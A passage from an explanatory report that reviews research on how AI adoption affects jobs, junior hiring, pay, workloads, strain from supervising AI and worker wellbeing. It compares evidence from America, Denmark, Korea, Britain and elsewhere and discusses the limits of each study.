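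Junior employees and people who carried out work designed by others bore most of the losses. The start-ups shrank mainly because people left, not because hiring slowed. About half of those who left took around six months to find another job, and many moved to lower-paid work that was less exposed to AI. Output rose at the exposed firms, and Gupta and colleagues infer that the remaining staff took over their former colleagues' tasks. This supports Cappelli's point that firms can cut employees without cutting the work, although AI presumably did some of that work.

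The largest cuts came at start-ups whose founders had a background in coding or computer science. This strengthens the case that AI was responsible, because founders who could put AI to use quickly would probably cut first. The result also held when the researchers left out technology industries, or California and New York.

New firms made up for the job losses. Markets with more exposed work gained about 6% more start-ups, which were smaller on average, and total employment hardly changed. Simintzi, one of the researchers, calls this positive "because we can create not more jobs, but more firms". But the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones. The share of managerial and senior positions rose by half a percentage point, so a junior employee who lost her job at one start-up may not have had the experience another required.

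### What finance chiefs expect

Neither study is a good guide to ordinary companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees. The survey asked about changes that the executives attributed to AI, so changes caused by a fall in sales, for example, would not count.

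When weighted to match the American economy, executives' answers implied that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected cuts, while small ones expected modest growth. Over three years, executives expected routine clerical workers' share of the workforce to fall by more than two percentage points, mostly at large firms, and skilled technical workers' share to rise, mostly at small ones.

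A clerk at a large insurer can't easily become an engineer at a small software company, so even a small net change could be hard on the people affected. The forecasts may also be wrong. Executives' forecasts of sales and wages have usually been fairly accurate, but companies don't record how many jobs AI removed. The same executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than their revenue and employment figures implied.

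### Tax records from Denmark and a study from Norway

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to Danish tax records, which cover every employee's monthly earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching.

Comparing changes since November 2022, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users about 4% more, but both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

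Employers that encouraged chatbot use also did not grow or shrink by more than 2% relative to others. The result was the same when they bought their own chatbot systems and trained their staff.

Young workers' employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, but it fell about as much at workplaces that did not encourage AI as at those that did. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points over two years. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that employers' encouragement of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the drop. They suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work.

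AI use is even higher in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports on a study that used three methods and data going back to 2015. The researchers found a slight negative tendency among people starting their careers, but it was not statistically significant.

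The Danish figures are precise but end in December 2024, so they cover the period when employees were getting used to chatbots and not the much heavier use of AI since.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely cited evidence of harm to beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper analysed US records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths.

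Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment grew by about 6%.

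Earlier versions of the paper gave declines of 13% and then 16%. Those figures came from a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting whole firms, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since.

Established employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the occupations most exposed to AI and those least exposed, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. At start-ups, by contrast, employment fell mainly because people left.

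Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, using American résumés and job ads, also found that fewer people were entering junior roles. They counted a firm as an adopter if its ads asked for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such ads capture the use of chatbots, which need no specialist to run them. The two American studies of firms may therefore have reached different results for junior staff partly because companies that recruit AI specialists differ from small ones that pay for a few coding assistants.

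### Interest rates, the pandemic or AI?

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that economic conditions are another explanation for the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and employment in exposed occupations was following a different pattern before then.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth before the adjustment and 17.8 points after it. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction, so it may be a poor guide to how the 2022 increases affected offices. A better argument against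 the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

The pandemic explains more of the decline. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, when people could do much of that work from home, and young workers' employment there rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It then fell by 30 points. The first 13 points only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

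Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. The smaller figure is better if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

ADP's clients aren't typical of American employers either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national household survey. The survey figure was compatible with no gap.

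The best evidence that AI has contributed to the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand work over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations where people mostly hand work over, and the effect was steadily smaller at older ages. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern. AI has probably reduced hiring of some beginners, but 19% is too high an estimate of its effect nationwide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

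### Why comparing firms and comparing occupations can give opposite answers

| Study | Who is compared | Total employment | Beginners | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavy AI spenders and firms that adopted later | 10.2% higher | 12% higher | Growing firms may buy AI sooner |
| Gupta and colleagues | Start-ups with more and less exposed work | 8% lower if all tasks are exposed | Most of the losses | Measures exposure, not adoption |
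| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | No difference, to within 2% | No difference | Ends in December 2024 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed American occupations | No widespread losses | 19% lower | Occupations differ in other ways |
| Baslandze and colleagues | None: executives' forecasts for 2026 | Less than 0.4% lower | – | Forecasts, not results |

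Suppose 200 young people work as software developers, 100 at firms that use AI and 100 at firms that don't. The firms with AI win customers from the others and expand to 110 young developers, while the other firms cut back to 70. Meanwhile, the number of young care workers rises from 200 to 220.

Comparing firms and comparing occupations can lead to opposite conclusions about AI's effect on jobs for young developers, even when both counts are correct. A researcher who compares firms finds that those with AI grew by 10% while the rest shrank by 30%. This suggests that AI creates jobs for young developers, but it misses the losses that adopters caused at other firms. A researcher who compares occupations finds that young developers' employment fell by 10% while young care workers' rose by 10%. AI then seems to destroy jobs for young developers, though the researcher can't tell which firms made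 the cuts.

Comparisons of occupations and comparisons of firms can also differ in sign even if AI had no effect. If high interest rates reduce the hiring of developers everywhere, a comparison of occupations will show a fall, but a comparison of firms won't, because it subtracts changes common to all firms. The same is true if firms without AI stop hiring juniors because they expect to buy AI next year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list such anticipation among the problems with comparing firms, along with poor measures of adoption and firms' choice of whether to adopt.

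The Danish results suggest that adopters were not taking business from their rivals, because by the end of 2024 they had not grown relative to them. A cause common to all employers, such as the economy or expectations about AI, better fits the Danish decline in young workers. Shifts of business between firms could matter more in America, where the heavy spenders did grow.

### What firms give beginners to do

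Junior hiring has fallen even though experiments usually find that AI helps inexperienced workers most. A firm that gets more work from each junior won't necessarily want more of them. If a senior data scientist can get a first draft from AI, she may not need a junior colleague to write it, however quickly he could do so with the same tool.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge found in textbooks and procedures, which is most of what graduates bring, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the link is no longer significant after controlling for the share of graduates.

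A strong bundle, meaning a job whose tasks are hard to split up, can make things worse for beginners. EIG's essay describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and has more time for clients. At many firms a junior colleague used to review those documents, and such a firm now needs one fewer associate. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows that a strong bundle can protect the senior post while the junior one disappears.

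The beginners firms do hire seem to spend more time directing and checking AI. In the Danish survey, roughly two fifths of the new tasks AI created involved using it to produce material such as marketing copy. Another third involved checking its output or its compliance with rules, and about a quarter fitting it into existing work. Software developers gave feedback to coding assistants, legal staff wrote rules for using AI, and teachers looked for homework written by chatbots.

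These figures cover workers of all ages, so they are only a rough guide to junior jobs. But they fit Grainger's account of juniors who take charge of finished work sooner, and LinkedIn's decision to teach its trainees coding, design and product management together. Checking AI's work is hard for beginners, though. A junior data scientist who has never cleaned a messy dataset may not notice when AI has done it badly.

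AI may also help people change occupations. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. AI may have helped them cope with unfamiliar work, or the unfamiliar work may have led them to start using AI. Either way, this helps people who can get hired, which young Americans seem to have trouble doing.

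### Pay has changed less than hiring

American employers have mostly adjusted how many young people they hire, not how much they pay them. In the ADP records, young people's starting salaries were not clearly related to how exposed their jobs were to AI. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises. The records could miss larger changes because they leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

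Average pay can be misleading when hiring changes. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) looked at American occupations whose exposure to AI had risen. It found no significant change in employment over three years, but average hourly pay was about 2% higher. The increase came from changes in who worked in those occupations and in the mix of full-time and part-time posts, not from higher pay for the same worker in the same post.

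Other American studies have had mixed results. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, linked surveys of firms' AI use in 2022 and 2023 to tax records of wages and found that exposed workers gained relative to others. Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that AI's association with faster wage growth had weakened considerably since large language models arrived. Much of the AI that firms used in 2022 and 2023 was not generative, so the two studies may describe different technologies.

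In Denmark, 97.7% of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings. This rules out the possibility that average pay did not change because large gains for some workers cancelled out large losses for others.

### Why people in the same job can gain or lose

Freund and Mann expect large gains and losses eventually. In their model, a worker must do every task in a job, including those she is less good at. When AI takes over one task, she spends that time on the others, so her skill at those tasks counts for more.

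Suppose two data scientists each spend half their time analysing data, a quarter framing questions and a quarter presenting results. Their output at each task is measured against an average of 100, and their pay rises and falls with their average output across the tasks, weighted by time. AI then takes over the analysis, and they each divide their time equally between the other two tasks.

| | Analysing | Framing | Presenting | Average before AI | Average after AI |
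|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at analysis | 140 | 80 | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| Better with managers | 80 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 120 |

The better analyst used to earn more than the other and now earns less, though both would have the same exposure score. The example leaves out AI's effect on the value of the job as a whole, which could raise or lower both salaries. It also leaves out that the better analyst could change jobs, which would limit her loss if another employer still needs her strengths.

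To estimate such effects, Freund and Mann needed to know how good people were at tasks they seldom did separately. They grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET into 38 kinds and inferred the skills of Americans in a long-running survey from their careers and wages. For example, software engineers write code, while economists write both code and papers. If someone has done both jobs, her pay as an engineer indicates how well she codes, which helps to infer from her pay as an economist how well she writes papers.

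In one projection, office staff who are best at processing information leave for other jobs and lose pay, while colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and gain. The largest gains in this projection go to people who enter the occupation because it no longer requires a skill they lacked. Average pay in the occupation can therefore rise while many of its former workers earn less.

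The April 2026 version of Freund and Mann's paper also allows for economy-wide effects. Its model projects that moderate exposure to AI would benefit workers on average, but high exposure would harm them. Social skills would become more valuable and analytical skills less so, and low earners would gain more than high earners. The Danish workers who changed occupation and got large raises resemble the people projected to gain most, but the projected losses had not appeared in Danish pay by the end of 2024.

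### How a study of pay can get the sign wrong

Freund and Mann let AI change how much time people spend on each task, but employers can also move tasks between jobs. In the May 2026 version of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans shows that a wage study that ignores these moves can mistake a loss for a gain, or the reverse.

Suppose AI lowers pay by 4% in exposed jobs that keep the same tasks. Employers move half of the workers in exposed occupations into broader jobs that include a more expert task, which adds 12 percentage points to their pay change and leaves them 8% better off. The other half are 4% worse off, so average pay rises by 2%. A study that treats the jobs as unchanged would conclude that exposure to AI raises pay, even though AI lowered it and the redesign more than offset the loss for half of the workers.

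Employers could instead split the jobs, so that half the workers lose their most expert task and 12 points of pay. The average would then fall by 10%, and the same study would greatly overstate the harm from AI. Because the error can go either way, researchers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. They have to find out how employers divided the tasks after adopting AI.

Gans's revised abstract no longer mentions the wrong-sign result and focuses on the boundaries between jobs. It still links changes in pay to changes in a job's most expert task, with the market price of expertise held constant. A finding that pay hasn't changed in exposed occupations could therefore still hide raises for people in broader jobs and cuts for people in narrower ones.

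### Firms that reorganised and firms that only adopted AI

None of these studies compares employment or pay at firms that reorganised jobs with those at firms that only adopted AI. The Danish study comes closest, because it looks separately at workers who took on new tasks because of AI. Their earnings changed no differently from those of people who did not use it. But a new task might mean an hour a week spent checking a chatbot's work in an otherwise unchanged job. The survey also did not record whether employers merged roles or moved people between projects, only whether they encouraged the use of AI, bought it or provided training in it.

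Even a study that recorded such changes would face the problem Henseke raises, that people may take up AI because their jobs are already changing. The INSEAD trial avoided this problem by assigning start-ups at random. But its only measure of employment was how many roles founders wanted to fill, which did not change, and it did not track pay.

Ahn and Carollo find that since large language models arrived, American workers with high AI exposure and adoption have become less likely than others to find or change jobs, but more likely to switch activities within their current job. They take this as a sign that firms are reorganising tasks internally while demand for these workers weakens. The findings don't show which firms reorganised, or whether their employees did better than those at firms that left jobs unchanged.

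Neither study recorded how the firms organised their work, so we can't tell from them whether task-based work contributed to the growth at heavy AI spenders or to the fall in young people's employment.

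## Workload, control over one's work and wellbeing

People who keep their jobs and their pay can still be worse off if the work gets harder. Looser roles might make the data scientist's work more interesting, because she can follow an analysis through to the finished product and make more decisions herself. They might also leave her with more tasks than she can finish, competing demands from several project leaders, and a lot of AI output to check.

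### Demands and control

Robert Karasek's 1979 model is a standard way to analyse this trade-off. It describes jobs by their demands and by how much control workers have. *Demands* are the amount of work, its pace and any conflicts between its parts. *Control* is the worker's freedom to decide how to do the work and her chance to use and develop her skills. Karasek predicted that jobs combining high demands with low control would cause the most strain, such as exhaustion and anxiety.

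| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| Low demands | Passive: she fills in the same report template every week | Low strain: she picks her projects and has plenty of time for them |
| High demands | High strain: software sends her urgent tasks all day | Active: she runs a difficult project in her own way |

Karasek expected people in active jobs, which combine high demands with high control, to learn a lot and stay fairly healthy. Researchers have since argued about whether control offsets demands or cushions them. If it offsets them, an extra task adds as much strain for a worker with a lot of control as for one with little. If it cushions them, the extra task adds less strain for the worker with more control. Reviews of the research have found more support for offsetting, so a firm that widens jobs shouldn't count on control to make the additional work harmless.

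A broader role gives the data scientist more control if she can finish a piece of work without waiting for another department. But it increases the demands on her if she inherits a colleague's tasks or if nobody has settled who is responsible for what. Under task-based organisation, she gains control if she chooses her projects and loses it if software assigns her to the most urgent one.

AI can affect both the demands of a job and workers' control over it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on AI and work, cites a study in which strain rose sharply when AI monitored workers, set their pace and took decisions away from them. When AI gave workers more control, strain fell even when demands stayed high.

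The review also uses a broader framework, the job demands-resources model. In this model, demands are anything that wears workers down, including the fear of losing their jobs, and resources are anything that helps them, such as training or supportive colleagues. The broader scope matters because AI can give workers more control over their work and also make them worry about losing their jobs.

### Employees who widened their own jobs

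Workers sometimes loosen their own roles without being told to. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) describe an American technology company where about 200 employees had access to AI tools and many began doing work outside their own jobs. The company paid for the tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Between April and December 2025, the researchers observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal messages and interviewed more than 40 people in engineering, product, design, research and operations.

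They found that work intensified in three ways. First, people took on more kinds of task. Product managers and designers began writing code, researchers did engineering work, and people attempted things they would once have put off or outsourced. Some of this work might previously have justified hiring someone.

Work also spread into breaks. Employees sent prompts at lunch, in meetings and while waiting for files to load, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, but some employees later realised that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

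The third form was doing more things at once. People ran several agents in parallel, revived old tasks because AI could handle them in the background, or wrote code by hand while AI produced another version. They had to keep switching their attention and checking the results. As people saw how fast their colleagues were working, they came to expect that speed, even though managers had not necessarily asked for it.

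Employees liked depending less on colleagues, getting immediate feedback and feeling they had a partner that kept the work moving. Many found it rewarding to do things they could not have done before. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that the biggest surprise was how differently people spoke about single moments and about their work as a whole. They described working with AI as exciting in the moment, but when they looked back, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off.

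When roles loosen without a plan, some workers can end up with extra work, as the engineers did. They had to review and correct code that colleagues had produced with AI, coach people who were "vibe-coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI), and finish work that others had left half done. Many of the requests for this help came through chat messages or quick conversations at their desks. In Karasek's terms, the product managers gained control along with their new tasks, while the engineers mainly faced higher demands because of other people's choices.

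This is unusually direct evidence about looser roles, because people did start doing one another's work. But it comes from one company, and the researchers had no similar company without AI to compare it with. They also relied partly on employees' memories of what had changed. They describe the research as still in progress, and they present burnout and falling quality as risks rather than results they measured.

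Ranganathan and Ye recommend that firms agree on norms for using AI. For example, a team might have to hear one counterargument before making a major decision, or hold back routine notifications until a natural break. These rules could reduce interruptions, but they wouldn't give the engineers any time for reviewing. To create that time, the company would have to redesign their jobs, hire more engineers or limit what their colleagues can hand over.

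### The strain of supervising AI

The programmer Willison (2026) reports getting a lot done by working on two or three projects in parallel with AI, but having almost no mental energy left for the day after an hour or two.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. In its survey of 1,488 full-time American workers, 14% of the AI users said they had ever experienced it, which suggests that it isn't typical (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). The people most at risk used several tools or supervised several AI agents. Bedard, a partner at the consultancy BCG, says they included people whom others saw as very high performers. The researchers link brain fry to more errors, decision fatigue and a wish to quit.

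The question covered any past experience of brain fry, so the share who have it regularly is presumably lower. But the number of people at risk may grow, because some firms reward heavy AI use. The article, as quoted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), says Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when assessing engineers' performance. It also says some ways of using AI can reduce burnout.

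*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) is a small field study of 22 programmers. Those who used AI suggestions inside their code, or who asked a chatbot for help, found a task less demanding than those who worked without AI. Using both together was more demanding than using the suggestions alone, possibly because of switching between them. The programmers also recorded 445 tasks from their normal work and rated the ones they did with AI as more mentally demanding. People may save AI for difficult problems, so it didn't necessarily make those tasks harder.

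A randomised trial of Copilot by Dillon and colleagues is more reassuring, though it tested a tool older and simpler than agents. Regular users gained uninterrupted time. An assistant that summarises messages reduces interruptions, but agents add them whenever they need an answer, and the trial ended before many office workers had agents to supervise.

### Where the saved time goes

A worker who saves an hour with AI can rest, do more work or go home. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers about this in May and June 2025 for the country's central bank. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved almost nothing, and a few saved more than 20%.

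Workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. But in their data, leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points of time at work, about half an hour a week, so some of the saved time probably went elsewhere.

Saving time made people a little more satisfied with their jobs. On a scale from −5 to +5, workers who saved the average 3.8% of their time reported an improvement in job satisfaction about 0.15 points larger than similar workers with the same output who saved none. For those who saved 20%, the difference was about 0.8 points. These figures are based on workers' own estimates of what AI did for them, some of which are surprising. More than a third of users, for example, reported that their output had fallen.

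American data suggest the opposite. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which about 124,000 people outside the technology sector each recorded how they had spent one day. After ChatGPT's release, the workweek grew by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI than in one at the 25th. People in exposed occupations also spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

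It is hard to believe that ChatGPT caused an increase that large by the end of 2023. Even if half the people in the more exposed occupation had used it and nobody in the less exposed one had, each user would have had to work seven and a half hours longer to account for it. Other changes in exposed occupations probably contributed. The study measured exposure rather than use, and the diaries come from different people each year, so it can't show whether anyone's hours rose after they started using AI.

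The study's evidence on control is more useful. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours in jobs that could be done remotely rose more in occupations more exposed to AI monitoring. The link between exposure and longer hours was also stronger where a few employers dominated local hiring for an occupation. Workers who can't easily leave have little chance of turning higher productivity into free time.

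The Danish tax records described earlier showed no effect of chatbots on hours, but they would not capture a prompt sent at lunch or in the evening. The Korean and American findings can both be right for different workers. Suh and Oh think workers keep the saved time when their output targets stay fixed. If an employer raises the target or adds a second role, workers lose that time.

### Which technologies go with better or worse lives

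The Institute for the Future of Work (2025) describes, in *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing*, a three-year British research programme that studied how workplace technology relates to people's lives as a whole. The programme surveyed about 5,000 UK employees and held 12 focus groups. Participants said how often they used each kind of technology and how technology had changed 18 aspects of their jobs. They also completed the EQ-5D-3L, a standard health questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

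| Frequent users of | Reported gains | Reported losses | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, phones and messaging | Learning, flexibility, using own ideas | Worse career prospects | Higher |
| AI and machine-learning software | Using own ideas, making decisions, pay, career prospects | Greater fear of losing their jobs | Lower |
| Robotics | Pay, career prospects, fairer appraisal | Greater fear of losing their jobs | Lower |
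| Wearable devices | Pay, regular hours, fairer appraisal | More work, repetition, monitoring and fear of losing their jobs | Lower |

AI users said they had more control over their work, but their quality of life was lower. The broader model can explain this, unlike Karasek's two dimensions, because it counts insecurity as a demand. Soffia, Skordis and colleagues, in *What impact does exposure to workplace technologies have*, argue that insecurity cancels out many of the potential gains. They also found little evidence that new technology relieves people of routine work.

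The focus groups described heavier workloads in several trades. One manager's company no longer needed someone to write content because AI could produce it, but she now had to proofread everything, which took time from her other duties.

The survey has serious limits as evidence about AI. It measured each person only once, so it can't show whether the technology lowered anyone's quality of life. Professionals use laptops a lot and may be healthier for other reasons, while people who wear tracking devices may have harder jobs anyway. The institute published the first results in *Does technology use impact UK workers’ quality of life?* (2024), when far fewer people used generative AI, and the "AI" category covers many kinds of software. The questionnaire is also better at detecting illness than a dull or hectic week, because it offers only three levels for each problem.

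The institute says it can't tell whether the harm will fade as people get used to the newer tools, because nobody has followed the same workers for long enough.

### Surveys and panels that find little harm

Newer studies mostly find small effects, and some are positive. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed answers from 6,238 employed Americans in March 2026, about half of whom used AI at work. People who used it for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives and no more or less likely to have serious symptoms of anxiety or depression. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of kinds of task was also associated with a 13% higher prevalence of loneliness.

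Using AI could plausibly make workers lonelier because they depend less on colleagues, although the employees Ranganathan and Ye studied saw this as an advantage. But the link between AI use and loneliness appeared in the survey data only after adjustment for differences such as income and education, so it depends on whether those adjustments were the right ones. People were also surveyed only once, so the link may instead arise because lonely people use AI more.

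Finnish employees who used AI were neither more nor less satisfied with their jobs than others. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) used a 2023 national survey of 5,742 employees that measured each person's own use of AI. Users scored higher on work engagement, a measure of how enthusiastic and energetic they felt and how happy they were when absorbed in their work. The link was strongest among those who considered AI essential to their jobs. AI might therefore make work more absorbing without making people happier with their jobs, much as in the Californian researchers' interviews.

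Only 9% of the Finnish sample used AI themselves, and 99 people said it was completely true that AI was essential to their work. With so few users, a real effect on satisfaction could go undetected. Bryson and colleagues suggest that high trust and a strong welfare state may also protect Finnish workers. They note that two studies of reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor found satisfaction highest at moderate levels of AI adoption or exposure, and lower at high levels. People who post reviews aren't representative, but this pattern fits the finding that brain fry affects the heaviest users most.

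Data that follow the same people over time are scarcer. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used a German panel covering 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations exposed to AI with other workers, before and after AI became widely available. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Afterwards, there was no sizeable harm to the exposed workers' wellbeing or mental health, and their physical health may have improved because their jobs became less strenuous.

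That result is not fully settled, because a 2023 version of the study, publicised by the German labour research institute IZA, had found lower job and life satisfaction among workers exposed to AI. The panel also ended before generative AI arrived, and the study measured workers' exposure to AI rather than their use of it.

Other European evidence shows that the effects depend heavily on the kind of work. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a 2026 study of more than 8,000 employees in 27 countries, found only a small negative link between AI exposure and wellbeing, and employees with more exposure did not feel more threatened. *The unequal health effects of smart tech in the workplace* (Arntz, Findeisen and colleagues, 2024) found that digitalisation worsened the health of German manual workers, whose tasks became more complex and stressful. Technology that reduces physical strain can still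 leave workers with harder decisions or less freedom in making them.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that ordinary AI use seriously harms the average worker. They provide much less evidence about people who supervise agents for most of the day, because few people did this when researchers collected most of the data. None of the studies recorded whether the employer had merged roles or moved to task-based organisation.

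### Heavier workloads and missing managers

In Korn Ferry's (2026) survey, however, 61% of professionals were covering more than one role, 62% said their workloads had become significantly heavier over the past two years, and 44% felt stretched beyond their capabilities. The firm also reports that 42% of organisations had cut management roles in the past year and that 55% of the remaining managers were exhausted. Among workers, 39% said a lack of managers left them without direction, one of the drawbacks of looser roles that advocates tend to overlook.

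The survey can't show that AI caused any of this. Korn Ferry has published no comparison between AI users and other workers, or between companies that cut managers and those that didn't, so it is impossible to know how many managers would have been exhausted anyway. Workers who say they cover more than one role could include both a LinkedIn builder who enjoys doing design and engineering and someone doing a dismissed colleague's work against her will.

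The release does include one figure directly about AI, which is that 52% of "AI-weary" workers said AI had increased their workloads. But it doesn't include the number of AI-weary workers, and people who are tired of a technology are more likely than others to complain about it.

Korn Ferry's explanation, according to HRD's *Is AI making employees' workloads heavier?*, is that when firms cut staff, AI takes over only part of a departing employee's work and the rest falls on colleagues. HR Dive also reports that Korn Ferry's researchers blame leaner workforces. The survey doesn't test this explanation, which is close to Cappelli's argument. Korn Ferry also sells advice on organising companies, and its release recommends that employers "redesign roles", so it benefits if they believe redesign is the answer.

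### AI, staff cuts or a lack of redesign

No study separates these three causes, but a rough calculation suggests how much staff cuts can matter. Suppose a firm dismisses one of five people who each work 40 hours a week. The other four would have to work 50 hours each to cover everything. If AI saved 3.8% of the work, as in the Korean survey, they would still have to work about 48 hours. AI would have to save 20% of the work to keep them at 40 hours. At the Korean rate, the firm could cut only about one job in 26 without giving anyone more to do.

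When a firm dismisses people faster than AI reduces the work, the cuts probably add far more to workloads than AI does. AI can still be an indirect cause if the firm made the cuts because it expected AI to do the work. However, some firms cut staff because demand has fallen, and AI may save more time now than it did in 2025.

The direct harm from AI seems small on average and larger for the minority who supervise several agents or correct what others produce with AI. Fear of being replaced may affect more people, including many whose workloads haven't changed. In the British survey, this fear was the only harm that users of AI, robotics and wearables all reported.

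When firms adopt AI without redesigning jobs, this mainly affects who gets the extra work and how long it lasts. At the company the Californian researchers studied, engineers had too much to review because nobody had counted reviewing as part of their jobs. The law firm where most experts gave up on building AI tools made a similar mistake. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers who studied the firm, says in Lin that leaders often expect motivated employees to take on such work on top of their regular duties, which works only for a while.

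Redesigning jobs won't necessarily reduce the strain, however. Suh and Oh suggest changing jobs and incentives so that firms can turn saved time into output. Jolly of Employment Hero wants managers to decide how staff use the hours that AI frees. Either approach could make a firm more productive, but Korean office workers who now get an extra half-hour of rest each week might lose it.

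## Whether giving workers a say changes the result

Whether workers keep the time that AI saves depends partly on who decides how to use that time. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), which led the Pissarides Review, argues more broadly that AI's effects on workers depend less on the technology than on how employers introduce it. IFOW's *The Future of Work* (2026) calls institutions such as personnel policies and worker representation "the decisive factor" in whether innovation leads to shared prosperity or more inequality.

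The claim that management is decisive is much stronger than the claim that it makes some difference, which hardly anyone disputes. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that the same technology has different results at firms that differ only in how they treat their staff. What counts as a say also matters. An employer that wants to merge the data scientist's job with the analyst's might tell the workers affected a week beforehand, ask for their views while the plan can still be changed, or need the consent of their representatives.

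### What British executives reported

*What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics* (Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the Pissarides Review, surveyed senior executives at 1,012 UK organisations with at least 20 employees. It examined whether the effects of AI depend on *high-involvement management*, which invests in employees and includes them in decisions such as how to introduce technology. Executives rated 22 statements about how their organisation treats, trains, informs and consults its staff, and how much freedom it gives them. The researchers combined the answers into one score from 1 to 5.

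An organisation counted as an adopter if it had introduced "AI, robotic or automated" equipment or software in the past three years. About 79% had done so for physical tasks, and about the same share for mental ones. These figures are high partly because ordinary automation counted and partly because the researchers deliberately included many large firms. The 864 adopters also answered questions about the results:

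| | Adopters reporting gains | Adopters reporting losses |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of job | 79% created some | 56% eliminated some |
| Positions | 78% created some | 55% eliminated some |
| Skills | 83% needed new ones | 54% needed less of some |
| Job quality | 69% expected it to improve | 5% expected it to get worse |

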